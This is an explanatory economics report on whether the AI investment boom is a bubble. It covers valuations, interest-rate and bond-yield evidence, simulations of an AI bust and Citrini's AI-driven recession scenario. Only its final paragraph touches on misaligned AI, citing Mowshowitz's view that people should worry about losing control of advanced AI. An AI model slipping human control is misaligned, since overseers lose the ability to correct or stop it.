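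Optimists also disagree with some AI investors about how successful AI must be to justify the planned investments. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. Cahn and Evans could both be right, since Evans was defending what companies were spending at the time and Cahn was judging much larger plans. But if Cahn is right, slower technical progress could itself cause a crash. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has warned of this, although he considers a stall in progress unlikely.

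### Doubts on both sides

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who joined Bernstein in the conversation with Krugman, changes his mind from day to day about whether AI is a bubble. His main reason to suspect one is that AI companies have little hold on their customers. Google won about 90% of the search market, but people can easily switch between AI models, and a model will even explain how to move to a competitor if a customer complains about the price. Better models may not help, because few people will pay extra for the newest one once older ones are good enough for most purposes.

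Furman has two reasons for caution, and one is a mistake he made in April 2017. Tesla's market value had just passed those of Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and they made about 10 million. He called it a bubble. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so they would have to fall by about 95% to return to the price he was criticizing. A price can look impossibly high by ordinary measures and still turn out to be too low. The Tesla example doesn't show how often that happens, because people remember Tesla and forget the expensive companies that failed.

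Krugman finds the valuations hard to understand, because those who built the early internet mostly failed to capture the gains from it. But he sees none of the popular enthusiasm of earlier bubbles, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. That enthusiasm may exist in South Korea. According to Sharma, the value of the country's stock market rose from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, and some individual investors there gained more in 18 months than in their whole lives before.

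Academic experts are divided too. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists whether the amount of money riding on AI endangers the wider economy, and whether circular financing adds to the danger. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) printed six of their answers:

| Panellist | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
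| John Cochrane, Stanford | Wider economy | Disagree | Wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once, are more dangerous |
| Steve Kaplan, Chicago | Wider economy | Agree | The risk is probably real, but the expected benefits are well worth it |
| Loretta Mester, Pennsylvania | Wider economy | Agree | Hyperscalers dominate share indexes and have borrowed more, and suppliers fund customers |
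| Darrell Duffie, Stanford | Circular financing | Agree | The links make the system more fragile, though not necessarily inefficient |
| Campbell Harvey, Duke | Circular financing | Uncertain | Nvidia's customer financing is small beside its cash flow, unlike Lucent's in 1999 |
| Jonathan Parker, MIT | Circular financing | Disagree | Losses would stay inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds |

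If chip suppliers bear the losses from a bust in AI spending, as Parker argues, banks can keep lending to everyone else and the wider economy may avoid a recession. But the suppliers would have less money to finance the next round of data centres. Parker's argument also covers only part of the financing, since pension plans already hold AI debt through private-credit funds.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

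Furman's other reason for caution is what he calls "small probabilities of infinity", meaning that Anthropic does not need a high chance of taking over the world economy to justify its valuation.

Suppose investors pay $1 trillion for a company that has a 3% chance of becoming worth $40 trillion and a 97% chance of becoming worthless. Its expected value is 3% of $40 trillion, or $1.2 trillion, so the shares are not overpriced, even though they will almost certainly collapse. A high risk of a crash therefore doesn't by itself imply a bubble, which requires overpricing. AI shares can be fairly priced even if most of them are likely to fail.

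The same arithmetic makes such a share very volatile. If bad news cut the chance of success from 3% to 1.5%, the company's expected value would halve, even though investors had only slightly changed their view of AI's future. So a large fall in share prices is weak evidence that progress has stopped.

However, nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 2% chance, and at 2% the company would be worth only $800 billion. The value also falls if the payoff takes longer to arrive. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year, $40 trillion in ten years would be worth about $15 trillion today, and the company would need a 6.5% chance of success to justify its price. Rivals also cannot all take over the same markets, so if four companies each relied on a separate 3% chance, investors would have to believe there was a 12% chance that one of them would succeed.

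It also fails for debt. A lender to Anthropic who earns 8.5% interest gets no more than that if the company becomes worth $40 trillion, but could lose most of the loan if it fails. Lenders therefore need repayment to be likely, and a small chance of enormous success doesn't compensate them for a high risk of default. As AI companies fund more of their spending with debt instead of their own cash, the boom depends more on steady, ordinary revenue.

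A temporary fall in share prices can ruin investors who borrowed to bet on AI, even if they are right about AI in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects rapid AI progress, runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. It borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, and when they fell in July 2026 its banks demanded more collateral. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), the fund came close to collapse and had to sell many of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, so it had more than quintupled investors' money in the first half of the year.

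### Who would collect the payoff

If AI has a 3% chance of creating $40 trillion of value, the chance that a particular company's shareholders receive it is smaller. At 25 times earnings, a company worth $40 trillion would need yearly profits of about $1.6 trillion. If customers can switch as easily as Furman thinks, competition would push prices down. Most of the gain would then go to the people and businesses that use AI, and the companies that make it could earn modest profits even if it transformed the economy.

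Shareholders also need their property rights to survive. A government faced with mass unemployment, or with a company of unprecedented power, might tax the company's profits heavily or take control of it. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of losing the payoff through competition or politics, the company in the example would be worth $600 billion instead of $1.2 trillion. Extra money might also matter little if people were so rich that they had nearly everything they wanted, and it would be of no use to anyone after a catastrophe.

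AI could make owning capital more important. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which AI does most work and households control AI labour in proportion to their wealth. People who expect this compete to build up wealth beforehand, and accept a lower productive return on capital because owning it gives them a claim on future AI labour. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, from about 3% without the competition. Observed interest rates have not risen nearly as far, so either few investors expect such a future soon or investors expect the gains to be shared in some other way.

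### The interest-rate test

Interest rates on safe government bonds can reflect investors' expectations about AI without depending on which company wins. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract them.

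The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, even if they will be no richer later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, an aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, the paper's definition of a successful transformation, the rate would be 31%. A constant yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 2% risk adds about two percentage points to the rate.

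The effect on a bond's yield also depends on when the takeoff comes. Suppose growth is 2% a year for twenty years and then 30% a year for ten. Growth over the thirty years averages about 11.3% a year, so a 30-year bond would yield about 12.3% if everyone were certain of this path.

When investors are unsure, the result is less obvious. A promise of $1 in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, but only about 2.5 cents if the takeoff happens, because everyone will be so rich by then. With a 10% chance of takeoff, the bond is worth 90% of 41 cents plus 10% of 2.5 cents, or about 37 cents. That price corresponds to a yield of 3.3%. Other chances give these yields:

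| Chance of takeoff after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A low interest rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a takeoff, but they may still give it a small chance. High AI share prices are consistent with ordinary interest rates, because a 3% chance of an enormous payoff could justify a trillion-dollar valuation while raising the bond yield in this example by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

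Chow and colleagues also checked whether growth and real rates move together. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and higher growth expectations went with higher rates. But these data cover ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave before growth of 30%.

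In the January 2023 blog post that first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong, and that anyone who thought investors were wrong could bet on rates rising.

By 31 March 2026 the 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. Basil Halperin cited that figure in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) and concluded that investors did not strongly expect growth of 30% soon. He called this use of interest rates a "gut check" and said it would struggle to detect a rise in growth to 5%. He also doesn't think the views of San Francisco and Wall Street have to conflict, since AI companies could earn a great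 deal in a boom like that of the late 1990s without any takeoff.

The weight of this evidence depends on how well investors foresee unprecedented change. GMO (2026), an investment firm, argues that they seldom try to, and mostly assume current conditions will continue. In October 1929 investors paid 21 times earnings for stocks when earnings were unusually high, and in December 1974 they paid only 7.5 times earnings when earnings were unusually low. If investors misjudge even ordinary recoveries and slumps, their expectations about an AI takeoff may not be very reliable.

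### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate AI's influence by studying how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds moved around major model releases. They used 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also used a shorter window of 15 days each way. Because many releases came close together, they used a regression that allows one day to fall within several windows.

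Bond yields fell around the model releases, in some cases by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for weeks. They usually began falling before the release, perhaps because outside experts often had early access to the models.

To check whether this was chance, the study generated 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the analysis on each. It also split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 of the dates, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds tested:

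| Releases | 15 days each way | 30 days each way |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Results below 5% usually count as statistically significant. A different test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the bond data in time, gave weaker results of 8% and 15% for all releases. The estimates for good-news releases still showed falls when Andrews and Farboodi left out any three dates or controlled for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 showed no clear pattern.

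The fall in yields is puzzling because, under the interest-rate test, good news about AI should raise them. In a simple version of the theory, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these amounts are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible. They conclude more cautiously that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

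### Objections and rival explanations

The strongest empirical challenge is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025). Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning their developers did not let others download them. Björkegren added open models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones. The releases combined had almost no effect on yields.

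Investors may believe that open models spread the gains more widely, or that they lead more companies to borrow and invest. But Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, a difference that is central to Andrews and Farboodi's argument. The two studies use different sets of models, and both rely on a few dozen events in an unusual period. Because the pattern depends so much on which releases a researcher includes, it is weak evidence about what investors believe.

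If the fall in yields is real, it still need not mean that investors expect slower growth. Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- **Unequal gains.** A model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, lets AI benefit some households much more than others. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Those who lose from AI may want safe savings even as the economy booms.
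- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy people save a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer, they may buy more bonds and push yields down.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make the US government likelier to repay its debts. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case. However, the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against it.
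- **New kinds of goods.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. If AI mainly creates new products worth buying, such as treatments for ageing, extra money could remain valuable to people who are already rich, and they would keep saving.

PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, accepts part of this. It thinks AI may lower real interest rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run. These explanations considerably weaken the original test. Low real rates would no longer show that investors don't expect a takeoff, though high rates could still be a sign that they do.

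In the extinction half of the argument, people borrow to spend heavily because the world may end, but they must still repay the loans if it survives. Few people seem to manage their savings this way, perhaps too few to move the bond market.

### Inflation and interest rates in 2026

Bond yields became even harder to interpret in 2026. The yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% on 5 October, and stood at 5.48% on 13 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). These are nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation. If the whole rise of about one percentage point had been in real rates, it would correspond to the chance of a takeoff going from zero to more than a quarter in the worked example.

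Investors were mostly responding to other concerns. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* attributed the rise in yields to fears that inflation would force the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates. When AI shares fell sharply in October, frightened investors bought government bonds and yields dropped. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that yields rose again in November as worries about the Federal Reserve returned. The October drop came on bad news for AI companies, whereas Andrews and Farboodi had found yields falling around good news about AI progress.

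Real yields can also rise for reasons other than expected growth. By 17 November, long-term US real yields were at their highest in more than two decades, which on a simple reading of the test would mean that investors expected faster growth. EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026) reports that the economist Robin Brooks instead pointed to higher nominal yields and a fall in inflation expectations, which oil prices had driven up, and warned of a recession. Halperin thinks AI companies' borrowing probably raises real rates as well, whether or not their investments ever make money.

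Comparing bonds of different maturities could separate some of these causes. Central-bank policy mainly affects interest rates over the next few years, whereas a takeoff expected in the 2040s should raise the rates that investors demand for lending in that decade and leave rates for earlier years almost unchanged. But worries about government debt could also raise rates for the 2040s.

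## Economic models of how AI and a recession could cause each other

Market prices show what investors expect, but not much about how trouble at AI companies would spread to the rest of the economy, or the reverse, so economists study this with models and scenarios. An AI bust could cause a recession. A shock from outside the industry, such as expensive oil or higher interest rates, could cause a downturn that cuts AI spending. AI could also work so well that people lose their jobs and spend less, causing a recession. AI companies would lose money in the first two cases but might make money in the third.

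### How an AI bust would spread

A bust would first hit the people who build and equip data centres. Its direct effect on US GDP would be smaller than the sums in the headlines, because many of the chips come from abroad. Economists add up GDP like this:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in the United States, spending $6 billion on imported chips and servers and $4 billion on American construction, power equipment and labour. US GDP rises by only $4 billion, because economists subtract the part of the investment that was made in Taiwan and elsewhere. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses $4 billion of GDP and the chip-making countries lose most of the other $6 billion. The right amount to subtract is hard to measure, since part of the price of an imported Nvidia chip pays for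 design work in California.

Growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next, not on its level. Take an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, where AI investment has just risen from $500 billion to $800 billion and 60% of it goes on imports. That rise added 0.4 percentage points to growth. The next year could go several ways:

| AI investment next year | Change in the domestic part | Effect on growth |
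|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1.1 trillion | +$120 billion | +0.4 points |
| Stays at $800 billion | None | None |
| Falls to $400 billion | −$160 billion | −0.5 points |

Growth therefore falls by 0.4 points if AI spending levels off. Halving that spending would reduce growth by 0.5 points, though an estimate that left out imports would put the reduction at 1.3 points.

Large US banks expect a mild version of this in 2027. They forecast US growth of 1.9% to 2.5%, down from 2.6% in 2026, mainly because AI investment is past its fastest growth, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026). JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to a plane flying on one engine, so any worry about that engine matters more, but they expect only a benign slowdown in AI spending.

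A bust would also reduce spending by making shareholders poorer. If shares lost $12 trillion in value, the middle of the range in Hepp's stress test, and households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $360 billion a year, or 1.2% of the $30 trillion economy. That is more than twice the direct loss from halving AI investment, although some of the cut would fall on imports and foreigners own some of the shares. The banks expect high share prices to keep well-off Americans spending in 2027 while benefit cuts, energy costs and interest rates strain other households' budgets. If shares fell, few of those households could spend more to compensate.

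Losses could also spread through credit markets. In البيان's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026), Stefano Scarpetta, chief economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that if AI investments pay off later than planned, a sharp fall in asset values could leave companies unable to refinance their debts. Their defaults could hurt investors who had borrowed, then private-credit funds and banks. Insurance against default by large US AI companies has already become more expensive relative to insurance on other borrowers with good credit ratings.

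Falling chip prices would make this worse. When faster chips come out, the chips a company has pledged as collateral lose value, so it can borrow less against them. The OECD warns that high interest rates add to the strain.

All of this could happen even if AI met its users' expectations. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, warned in its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* that stronger competition could lower the profits investors expect from AI, cut investment and set off an abrupt fall in markets, even if AI raised productivity as hoped. Furman's worry about customers switching easily between models points to the same risk.

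An AI bust would also help some parts of the economy. The OECD finds that AI investment has raised the price of scarce inputs since 2024, including specialised components, energy equipment and building materials. A bust would make many of these cheaper for other builders. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates. That would help the housing market, where mortgage rates close to 7% have discouraged buyers, sellers and developers.

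### What the official and private simulations found

The OECD raised its forecast in December 2026 and now expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years. It also published a downside case in which energy prices stay high, share prices fall further and investors demand more compensation for risk. In that case, world growth would be lower by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to Век's *ОЭСР предупредила о финансовых рисках бума искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Together, these losses would leave world output about 1.3% below the main forecast by 2028.

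Skai.gr's *ΟΟΣΑ* (2026) reports that Scarpetta called this picture extremely bleak but stressed that it was not the OECD's baseline. Because energy prices cause part of the damage, 0.7 points is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the fall in share prices alone in the OECD's model.

Bloomberg's analysts simulated a harsher AI bust, which Ana Galvao described to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (*全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, 2026). In the simulation, US shares fall by 20%, uncertainty jumps, risky borrowers pay much higher interest rates than safe ones, and companies temporarily stop investing in data centres. World GDP is 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth almost stops. The losses might be larger if banks could not operate normally.

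The IMF had modeled a milder case for its October 2025 outlook, in which AI shares fell moderately and credit tightened. This reduced world growth by 0.4%, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026). The IMF added that a sharper fall in technology investment would increase the losses, and that the United States and Asia would bear most of them.

| Simulation | What goes wrong | Effect on the world economy |
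|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Growth 0.4% lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall further and investors demand more for taking risks | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, credit tightens and data-centre investment pauses | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |

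The results differ largely because the assumptions do. Bloomberg's scenario does as much damage in one year as the OECD's does in two, and it is the only one of the three that explicitly stops data-centre investment. The models also differ, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to that assumption.

If world growth would otherwise have been 3.3%, Bloomberg's case would reduce it to about 2%, a rate the IMF described in April as close to a world recession. Economists on average expect the US economy to grow 2.2% in 2027, so a near-stall would mean losing about two percentage points of growth. The examples above add up to a similar loss, with 0.5% from halving AI investment and 1.2% from poorer shareholders.

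Bloomberg's analysts assumed the pause in data-centre investment, so their simulation is useful evidence of how much a spending bust would hurt the economy, but it does not show that a 20% fall in shares would cause one. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 14% in the autumn, JPMorgan's economists still expected AI spending to grow in 2027. But Galvao thinks the risk of a sudden reversal is rising, because share valuations have slipped, finance has become harder to get and political opposition to new data centres is growing.

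In October 2026, the IMF warned that "growing leverage could be a catalyst" for a crash, since both hyperscalers and investors in AI shares are borrowing more (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*). The IMF also examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. One company's failure could therefore hurt its suppliers, investors and lenders together, but the IMF gave no estimate of the resulting loss of output in its warning.

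Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, made a longer-term argument in November. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports that its chief US economist, Michael Pearce, sees three weaknesses beneath a strong economy:

- Companies have borrowed heavily for AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that they issued $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to mid-November and will borrow another $420 billion in 2027.
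- Small businesses are creating a shrinking share of new jobs, so workers who lose their jobs would find it harder to get new ones.
- Companies have barely begun to reorganise their staff around AI, and they tend to make such changes in downturns.

Pearce expects the next recession to be deep and painful because the US government, with large deficits and rising interest payments, will have less money to fight it. His evidence on hiring is mixed. The payroll company ADP found that small businesses added 28,000 jobs in October, more than large employers did. Pearce gives no date for the recession and expects 2027 to be another strong year, with growth comfortably above the average forecast.

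None of these forecasters treats an AI-led recession as the baseline. In October, the IMF's main forecast put world growth at 3.4% in 2027, slightly above the OECD's forecast, even though it assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate. The simulations estimate how bad a crash could be, but not how likely it is.

### How an outside shock would reach AI spending

A severe outside shock hit the world economy in February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reported that world share prices had fallen by 8% by April, and that the IMF warned a long conflict could significantly slow AI investment. In June, Euronews (2026) reported that the OECD expected world growth of only 2.1% if the conflict continued into 2027. The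 OECD's Stefano Scarpetta warned then that many countries could face recession, and that weaker investment, including in AI, would probably raise unemployment.

The conflict did drag on, and in October oil still cost more than $100 a barrel (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). But AI investment stayed strong through the largest outside shock since the boom began, and the IMF credited it with offsetting the energy shock. This supports the expectation that the build-out will continue, but the test was incomplete because the United States did not have a recession and the largest companies could still borrow.

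The payback arithmetic helps to explain why expensive energy did so little damage. In the earlier example, $800 billion of equipment that lasted five years had to earn $320 billion a year, of which $80 billion covered running costs. Small changes have these effects:

| Change | Effect on the yearly balance | Share of the revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs rise by a quarter | $20 billion worse | 6% |
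| Investors want a return of 12% instead of 10% | $16 billion worse | 5% |
| Revenue falls 20% short | $64 billion worse | 20% |

Companies have to recover the price of a chip within a few years, so interest rates matter less for chips than for a house or a power station. Borrowing costs would have to rise a lot to do as much harm as an ordinary shortfall in sales. An outside shock is therefore more dangerous if it reduces customers' spending or makes lenders withdraw than if it only raises interest rates.

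Suppose a hyperscaler earns $150 billion in cash and invests $170 billion, borrowing the other $20 billion. A recession then cuts its cash by 10%, to $135 billion, perhaps because its customers advertise less. If it can still borrow, it can keep investing $170 billion by borrowing $35 billion. If it can't borrow and has no savings, it has to cut its investment by 21%, to $135 billion. A small developer that borrows 80 cents of every dollar it spends would have to cut its spending by at least 80% if its lenders withdrew.

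By these measures, AI spending was more exposed at the end of 2026 than when the war began. Four of the five biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and new AI debt had become harder to sell. Economists at the large banks expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two or three more times within four months. The rest of the economy had also lost some of its protection. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD found that households had been drawing on their savings, energy stocks had fallen and support measures had weakened public finances.

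A second energy shock would also make it harder for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. After an AI bust, it could cut them because demand and inflation would both be falling, and Bank of America's economists expect it would have to if AI capital spending collapsed. But expensive oil raises inflation while slowing the economy, so the Fed might keep rates high just as AI companies needed to refinance their debts. The IMF's October forecast assumed that oil and gas would flow through the Strait of Hormuz again by March 2027, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

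Customers' response to a recession is harder to predict. The OECD reports that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work and that most companies using it have not reorganised around it. Many of these companies could therefore cancel their subscriptions without much disruption. But if Pearce is right that companies restructure in downturns, a recession might push managers to replace staff with AI. AI sales to businesses could then recover before the economy did, and unemployment would be worse.

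### Citrini's scenario, step by step

In February 2026 the investment research firm CitriniResearch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, described a recession that AI causes by succeeding. The essay takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Citrini calls it a scenario and not a prediction. The events unfold in this order:

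1. In 2026 AI agents become good enough at programming for companies to build software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to cut their prices. They also lose sales when customers lay off staff, because they charge for each user.
2. The suppliers respond by laying off their own staff and spending part of the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do the same.
3. In early 2027 consumers' AI agents begin comparing every price and avoiding every fee. Delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and card companies lose income that had depended on customers' habits and impatience.
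4. Office workers who have lost their jobs take worse-paid work, which pushes down wages there too. Many had high incomes, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts optional consumer spending by 3% to 4%. Their savings hide the damage for a few months. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.
5. Software companies that private-credit funds had financed start to default in the third quarter of 2027. Life insurers hold many of these loans, regulators force them to set aside more capital, and markets crash in November.
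6. By June 2028 house prices are down 11% over a year in San Francisco, and investors start to doubt the mortgages of people who had well-paid jobs when they borrowed.

Each company acts sensibly when it replaces workers with AI, but together the companies reduce their own customers' incomes. Lower sales then give them another reason to replace workers. In an ordinary recession, companies that have built too much stop building until demand catches up, but in Citrini's scenario AI keeps getting better and cheaper, so nothing ends the layoffs.

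In Citrini's scenario, AI investment keeps rising throughout the recession. In its example, a company that spends $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI later spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total spending falls by 14%, from $105 million to $90 million, while its AI budget quadruples. Nvidia still reports record revenue, and hyperscalers still invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter. This recession would therefore increase funding for AI research.

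### Where the extra output would go

Citrini's essay describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired the essay as speculative fiction, thinks this idea is its central mistake, because somebody receives the income from everything an economy produces. If a delivery app loses its fee, the customer, the driver or the restaurant keeps the money. A company that pays less for software benefits much as it would from a tax cut.

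He also doubts that AI suppliers could keep the savings for long. A company might pay $70 for AI that replaces $100 of labour, but after a month or two competition would cut the price to $7, and then to 70 cents. Customers would pay less for many things and have more money to spend on others. People could live better on lower wages, and some of the new spending would create jobs.

This is a strong objection to the idea that income disappears, but income does not create demand until somebody spends it. Suppose $100 moves from a worker who would have spent $90 of it to a shareholder who spends $30. Demand falls by $60 unless companies invest more, prices fall or the government steps in. Building data centres would replace some of the lost spending, though much of that money would go abroad for chips. Demand could therefore fall, but only if spending dropped faster than all these adjustments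 could offset it.

Debt makes falling prices more dangerous, because a mortgage payment stays the same when wages and prices drop. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the mortgage crisis is implausible. A borrower who puts down 20% on a $1 million house owes $800,000. If prices fall 11%, the house is worth $890,000, so an owner who loses a job can sell it and repay the lender. Prices would have to fall by more than 20% before the lender was at risk on a new loan like this, and by even more once the borrower had repaid part of it.

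### How fast companies would adopt AI

Citrini's timetable requires AI agents to become reliable and spread through most of the economy in about a year. Mowshowitz expects much of this eventually, but not so soon, because there would not be enough compute. Its price would rise, and many of the uses in the scenario would become too expensive. Some services also depend on more than information. The journalist Timothy Lee argues that home buyers still want to meet a person and see the house, and cites Redfin, a property company that tried and failed to undercut estate agents years ago.

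When the tasks in an economy depend on one another, total output grows only as fast as the slowest task allows, however quickly AI improves at the rest, according to work by Jones and Tonetti (2026) described in the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*. If a loan takes ten hours of paperwork and two hours of meetings, automating all the paperwork lets each employee handle at most six times as many loans.

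The weakest-link argument counts more against explosive growth than against layoffs, because a bottleneck like this slows growth without necessarily protecting jobs. A bank that made 100 such loans needed 1,200 hours of work, or 12 hours per loan. At two hours per loan, it needs only 400 hours if cheaper loans double demand to 200. Customers would have to want six times as many loans as before for employment to stay the same.

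### How governments would respond

In Citrini's scenario, a divided Congress is slow to respond as unemployment rises. By early 2028, tax receipts are 12% below official projections because most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages.

Mowshowitz finds this hard to believe in a country where production is booming. During the pandemic, governments sent people money while the economy was producing less, which helped push up prices. In the scenario, the economy produces more and prices are under pressure to fall, so the government could send households money with much less risk of inflation, and voters would demand that it do so. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks ordinary monetary policy would be enough, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

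Congress and the Federal Reserve might be able to help but unwilling to do so in time, and a few months' delay could matter a great deal if insurers and credit funds were already failing. Taxing the companies that gain might also be harder than taxing wages, since companies can move profits to low-tax countries more easily than workers can move. Still, a recession would last for years only if both Congress and the Federal Reserve failed repeatedly, and the Federal Reserve has acted quickly in recent crises.

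### The scenario's dates against the data

Several of the dates in Citrini's essay have now passed. The essay puts US job openings below 5.5 million in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening. That means roughly 9.4 million unemployed people, or about 5.5% of a labour force of 170 million.

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Share prices peak in October 2026 | US indexes set records in early October, and the Nasdaq 100 then fell 14% by late November |
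| Output grows quickly through 2026 | GDP grew by more than 2% in every quarter, and by 3.4% in the third |
| Unemployment is about 5.5% in October 2026 | It was around 4% |
| The ten-year government bond yield starts falling from 4.3% towards 3.2% after October | It was 4.85% in late November |
| A recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027 | The average forecast for 2027 is growth of 2.2% |

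The boom came when predicted, but without the predicted job losses. Pringle reports that the Sahm rule read zero in September and October, meaning that average unemployment over three months had not risen above its low of the previous year. The rule signals a recession when that average rises at least half a percentage point above the low. The OECD also found no evidence so far that adopting AI had reduced overall employment.

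These figures are stronger evidence against the dates than against the mechanism. A product manager who loses a job and starts driving for Uber is still employed, so total employment can hide some of the damage Citrini describes. Wages and hiring in office jobs would be a better test. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that AI was already affecting some jobs, and Goldman Sachs's chief US economist expects the larger effects no earlier than 2028. Forecasts for 2027 also call for some caution, because most forecasters do not predict recessions until they have nearly arrived.

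### Whether such a recession could come before takeoff

By 2028, the AI systems in Citrini's scenario write almost all code, complete research projects lasting many weeks and are smarter than nearly everyone at nearly everything. Mowshowitz points out that such systems would also speed up AI research, so a takeoff would already be under way. He thinks people in that world should worry less about a recession than about losing control of AI altogether. If he is right, the recession in the full scenario cannot come before takeoff.

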